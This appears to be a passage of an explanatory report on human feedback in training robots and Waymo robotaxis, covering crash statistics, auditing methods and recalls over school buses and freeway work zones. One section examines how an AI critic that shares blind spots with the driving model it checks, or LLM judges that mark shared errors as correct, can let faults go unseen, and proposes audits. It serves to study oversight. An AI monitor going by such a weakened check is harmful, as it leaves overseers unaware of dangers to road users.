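The finished policies succeeded in 269 of 300 attempts on five real-robot tasks, compared with 251 for HIL-SERL, the earlier system that relies on human corrections. During training, a person controlled the arm for 0.77% of the steps instead of 54%. Total help hardly changed, at 56% of steps, but nearly all of it was automatic. When the team removed the structured plans, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested, so people or software must still prepare a workable plan for each new task.

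The 0.77% includes only the time a person spent controlling the arm. Someone still had to be ready to take over for safety, mostly early in training, and the paper does not measure that waiting time. If one person has to watch each robot throughout, the system reduces that person's work but may not reduce the number of people needed.

### Shared blind spots

A critic is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the driving model. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 mistakes in a month, and the critic misses 5% of them at random. The developers fix the 950 it flags, so 50 remain. If the critic again misses 5% the next month, two or three are left.

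Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 mistakes involve a worker's hand signals, which both models misread because they inherited the same weakness. The critic misses 90 of these and 45 of the other 900, so 135 mistakes remain. A month later, about 83 remain, 81 of them involving hand signals. The number of flagged mistakes has fallen from 865 to 52, so the developers would see rapid improvement even though the cars still misread workers' hand signals.

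Studies have found that language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models from different companies also shared many. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

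When one of these models judged another, it marked their shared wrong answers as correct. RoboJev could have a similar problem, since other AI models labeled about a fifth of its training examples. The filter kept only examples on which those models agreed, so it would not remove a mistake they all made.

The 60% figure comes from older models answering exam questions and can't be applied directly to cars. A driving critic also has an advantage over the driver because it can review a log knowing what happened next. If the car failed to notice a worker who then jumped aside, the jump may reveal the mistake, but hindsight helps much less when the car ignored a hand signal and nothing happened.

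### Where is the ground truth?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, objects to relying on synthetic data to develop robotaxis. "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" he asks in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. In the same article, Missy Cummings objects to using simulated data both to build and to validate simulators.

In the WorldLens tests, a driving model that scored between 71% and 79% on open-loop tests in generated worlds completed only 7% to 14% of its routes when it had to drive through them. Companies claim to have much better simulators than the research ones used in those tests. Waabi, a self-driving company, told Axios that its simulator scored 99.7% for realism in paired tests, which compare how a vehicle drives in simulation and on the road. That is useful evidence about the vehicle, but the simulated people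 around it also have to behave realistically.

Waymo has a reasonable answer to part of the objection. Software can use the explicit objects and road layouts from its model to check trajectories in the car and to give the critic verifiable signals. The results of Sun and colleagues support combining a critic with such calculations, but theirs used object boxes and maps supplied with the data. A car depends on its own perception system, which may miss the worker.

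Waymo also cites its record on the road. Crashes are evidence that doesn't depend on the critic's output or the simulator's accuracy. But serious crashes are too rare to show which dangerous driving habits the critic missed last month.

### Auditing the critic

People would have to review driving that the critic passed, as well as driving that it flagged, to find out what it misses. They should watch the original camera footage without seeing the critic's verdict, since suggestions can influence annotators. At least two people should judge each clip independently, and the company should report missed dangers separately from missed discomfort.

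The sample would have to be large. If one passed clip in 10,000 contains a missed fault, a random sample of 3,000 would probably contain none. Finding about 30 would mean watching 300,000 clips. At 20 seconds each, watching them once would take about 1,700 hours, or a week's work for 42 people. Having two reviewers watch each clip would double that, but would still take far less time than watching everything. Reviewing more clips of work zones, motorcyclists and darkness would find important faults sooner, as long as the analysis corrects for the uneven sampling.

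Checking the critic against complaints would take less work, because Waymo already collects feedback from riders and communities. If they report 40 genuine faults and the critic had independently flagged 30 of them, it missed a quarter of the reported faults. This check would not count faults that nobody noticed, so it can't replace the random sample.

Kim and colleagues recommend testing each combination of judge and judged model against known answers. Waymo would then have to repeat the test whenever it retrains the base model that its driver and critic share, because both could acquire the same new weakness.

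## Are the resulting vehicles safer, and does human feedback explain it?

An audit can find faults that a critic misses, but only crash records can show whether fewer people get hurt. Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. Waymo calculates that over 271 million rider-only miles, its cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than average human drivers would have had. The figures cover five metropolitan areas through the end of June 2026.

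These differences are large, and on city streets they are probably real. It is much harder to tell how much human feedback contributes to them.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires from companies running automated vehicles. The figures for human drivers come from state police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. These figures cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

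Busy districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights human crash rates by where its own cars drive. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the human benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles, even if human drivers in that city split their mileage evenly and average 4.

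Police records also miss many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own vehicles. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not adjust the human rate for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

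A fleet's crash rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it is also fairer to compare it with the human rate of crashed vehicles than with the rate of crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Measured against the rate of crashes, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look about 78% worse than them.

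The table gives Waymo's counts for the main types of injury crash. The totals follow from its published percentages and include types not listed.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
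| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| All types | About 1,024 | About 183 |

Some robotaxis drive with no occupants to injure, but that can't explain much of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. The comparison counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car, so it leaves out a collision between two other cars trying to avoid a robotaxi that stopped abruptly. Police data also leave out vehicles that contribute to a crash without being touched, but robotaxis may cause more of these crashes than people do. The mileage data are also too coarse to adjust for the time of day. When Waymo can't get a police report in time, it marks the severity of a possibly serious crash as unknown. Its count of serious crashes is only about three, so two more would lower the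 95% figure to 91%.

### Checks from outside the company

Three papers behind the method have passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*. One sets out the human benchmarks. Another covers Waymo's first 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). In the third, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and split it by type of crash. Waymo's later releases use the same methods, but the reviewed results cover only about a fifth of the current mileage. Waymo publishes its list of crashes, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

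The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison for July 2021 to December 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Federal reports include trivial bumps, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), that left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, while the human data covered about 222 billion miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

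These figures are enough to work out how much of the result could be luck. The ratio of the two rates is 1.28/4.06, or 0.315. The human rate implies about 901,000 crashes, so the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√(1/64 + 1/901,000) = 0.125

The 95% confidence interval is 0.315 × e^(±1.96 × 0.125), or 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo therefore had 60% to 75% fewer crashes, if chance is the only source of error. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, so more data on human drivers would hardly narrow the range.

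The interval doesn't account for mistakes in deciding which crashes were reportable. But at the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 for such mistakes to explain the whole difference.

The same approach works for serious injuries, but with only three crashes it requires an exact method. The 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes. Dividing both ends of that range by the 58 crashes expected of human drivers gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Three crashes are too few to estimate the reduction precisely, but the gap is too wide to be explained by luck.

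The IIHS result varied a lot by city. ConsumerAffairs (2026) lists crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the gap between that figure and IIHS's 35% must come from what each study counted, because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes across all four cities, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's.

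Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police records. Swiss Re, a reinsurer that worked with Waymo, counted claims that other people made against the driver's liability insurance. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a second study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. In that study, the reductions were still 86% and 90% against a tougher benchmark, people driving recent cars with modern safety features. So the age of the average American car explains little of Waymo's advantage.

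Critics object that the cars keep to mapped urban roads, that severe crashes are few and that too much of the data comes from the company (Quartz, 2026). The IIHS study partly answers the last objection, although it also relied on crash reports that operators file. The objection about roads still holds, because the 82% and 95% figures apply only to surface streets. Waymo excludes freeways from its comparison because its cars have driven few miles on them.

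### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it hasn't driven far enough to make one. A calculation called the rule of three shows why.

If a fleet kills people at an average rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* = ln 20, or about 3. Driving *n* miles without a death therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate is below 3/*n*. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. Showing that a fleet's rate is below 1.09, just under that range, would take 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. For a rate of 1.34, it would take about 224 million.

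Waymo's 271 million miles come close to the first figure and exceed the second, but the rule works only if nobody has died. Waymo's summary counts fatal crashes among serious ones and doesn't report them separately. With a single death, the distance needed at the 1.09 rate rises to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor match for a city fleet because it includes freeways and country roads.

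Even a fleet that killed people half as often as human drivers would probably fail the test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none, so failing would not mean that the cars were dangerous.

Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars could prevent deaths, but the result depends on how well the simulator reproduces what people did.

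### Other operators, trucks and robots

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because it had no mileage for the other companies. It counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies, including crashes with a supervisor aboard. Without mileage, these counts don't show how safe each company's vehicles are. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports IIHS's complaint that differing reporting rules in the US make accurate comparison difficult.

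Crash counts that don't account for mileage can also make the largest fleet look the least safe. *California to Waymo* (2026), in the trucking publication Land Line, reports that Waymo vehicles were in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes that California had recorded by 19 November. In Los Angeles, crashes involving Waymo's cars tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while its crashes per million miles were falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

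Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which lets it include every company that reports to NHTSA. It acknowledges that this comparison doesn't measure crash rates. Waymo's own figures show how a mix can mislead. Waymo had about half as many injury crashes from running into the back of another vehicle as expected of human drivers, but these made up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected of human drivers. Judged by share alone, they would look like a special weakness. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often.

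Driverless trucks will need their own safety record, since driving a loaded truck on a freeway is very different from driving a taxi in Phoenix. Aurora plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030, according to Land Line. If a company's heavy trucks completed California's 500,000 supervised test miles without a serious crash, the rule of three would show only that their serious-crash rate was below six per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on city streets is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles.

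Injury rates for robots in workplaces and homes are most naturally measured per hour of use near people. The robot experiments described earlier counted completed tasks, collisions or interventions, and their test runs were far too short to measure injuries. If 1,000 home robots each worked two hours a day for a year without an injury, they would log 730,000 hours, which would put the injury rate below about one per 243,000 hours. A household that used its robot for two hours every day could still have a 0.3% chance of an injury each year. A useful injury register would also have to record whether the robot was running a learned policy and which version, because a robot that learns at work may behave differently a month later.

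### What else changed along with the training

Waymo's safety record reflects its whole service. Its cars have lidar, radar and cameras that look in every direction, follow detailed maps within chosen areas, and are designed to keep to the speed limit. They can request help from remote staff, and Waymo can suspend a route or a city when conditions get bad. IIHS's president, David Harkey, pointed out that human drivers may be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. Any competent automated driver would benefit from avoiding these problems, whether it learned from demonstrations, preference labels or simulated trial and error.

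The crash rate over time doesn't separate these causes either. Waymo's previous release (2026), published in June, covered about 220 million miles to the end of March. Its rounded figures imply 150 to 160 injury crashes, so the next 51 million miles added between 23 and 33. The rate would then have fallen from about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles to 0.55. That drop could be chance, and even if it were real, the fleet's software, hardware and mix of streets all changed during those years.

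To isolate one kind of feedback, Waymo would have to train two versions of its driving model that differed only in that feedback, assign them at random to identical cars on the same streets, and give both the same remote help. The simulated tests of takeover training came close to this design, but without real traffic. On the road, the obstacle is mileage. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between crash rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ at the usual 5% level, each version needs about

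7.84 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/(*r*₁ − *r*₂)² miles

An experiment could measure the effect of human feedback by comparing crash rates for two versions of the driving software, one trained with the feedback and one without. If the version without it had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other had 20% fewer, each would have to drive about 527 million miles to detect the difference. At four million miles a week for the whole fleet, the experiment would take five years, and both versions would be obsolete by then. If the feedback halved the crash rate, 35 weeks would be enough.

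Counting specific mistakes would be much quicker. Suppose one version of the software wrongly passes a stopped school bus in 1 of 100 encounters and the other in 1 of 1,000. About 1,100 encounters for each version would be enough to detect the difference. A company wouldn't need to hold back a safety fix to run this test, because updates usually reach a fleet in stages. For a few days, cars with and without the fix drive in the same cities, and the company can compare their mistakes per encounter. The comparison would show whether the people who reviewed the mistake had managed to correct it, though not how many injuries the fix prevents.

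Two of Waymo's recent problems are a rougher test of that cycle, in which people find a fault, engineers fix it and the company releases new software.

### School buses

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the school-bus fault to an update dated 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the update changed how they predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then classify itself as in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

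Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October after a media report about a car that drove around a bus in Atlanta on 22 September, passing close to children getting off, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). By then Waymo's engineers were looking into a rise in such events, which they traced to the August release. The company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

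Up to this point the cycle had worked reasonably well. Testing before the August release missed the fault, but people then found it, identified the cause and changed the software before anyone was hurt.

Austin's school district reported five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the fix. Topka, an NHTSA official, cited 19 incidents in Austin in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) and asked whether Waymo had stopped driving in the city at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. The NTSB lists further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, and Audacy reported another on 25 March.

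In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. That is a bad sign, but it doesn't prove the fix did nothing, because Waymo was driving more miles by then and schools were watching for its cars. The violations may also have had several causes. The one on 12 January followed a remote agent's wrong answer, which correcting the car's predictions would not prevent.

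Comparing the number of violations per stopped bus before and after 17 November 2025 would settle much of this. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the filing gives no rates. The company told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can break the law without getting a citation.

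### Freeway work zones

After 13 of its cars drove into freeway work zones in April and May 2026, Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled the software. According to its filing with NHTSA, the remedy included new software meant to recognise work zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. The remedy also changed how Waymo tracked planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a work zone. If the incursions had stopped, nobody outside the company could have told which change was responsible.

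Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Public freeway rides returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the return followed software upgrades, simulation and testing.

The incursions started again in the autumn. Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), citing the new recall documents, that Waymo's cars had eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

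California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incursions came after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, but it did not yet have a permanent remedy.

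This is a clearer failure of the cycle than the school bus case. People had reviewed the spring incidents, and Waymo had changed the software and tested it in simulation, but cars with the new software still drove into closed lanes. The company also reacted more slowly the second time. In May, its safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered a work zone. In the autumn, cars were still entering closed lanes more than five weeks after the first new incident.

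The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in Waymo's crash comparison even if it had included freeways. The company can have an excellent injury record on city streets while its cars keep making a mistake that endangers road workers.

The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a car enters a closed lane in fewer than 1 of 5,000 encounters with a freeway work zone, Waymo would need 15,000 encounters without an incursion, according to the rule of three. It can collect some of them in California, where it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo would have to count each takeover near the cones as a failure unless it could show that the car would have stayed out of the closed lane.

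Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerned people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had been obeying a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. Even if an annotator correctly labels the officer's gesture in every frame where it is visible, a car also has to learn that a signal to stop still applies while the officer is hidden.
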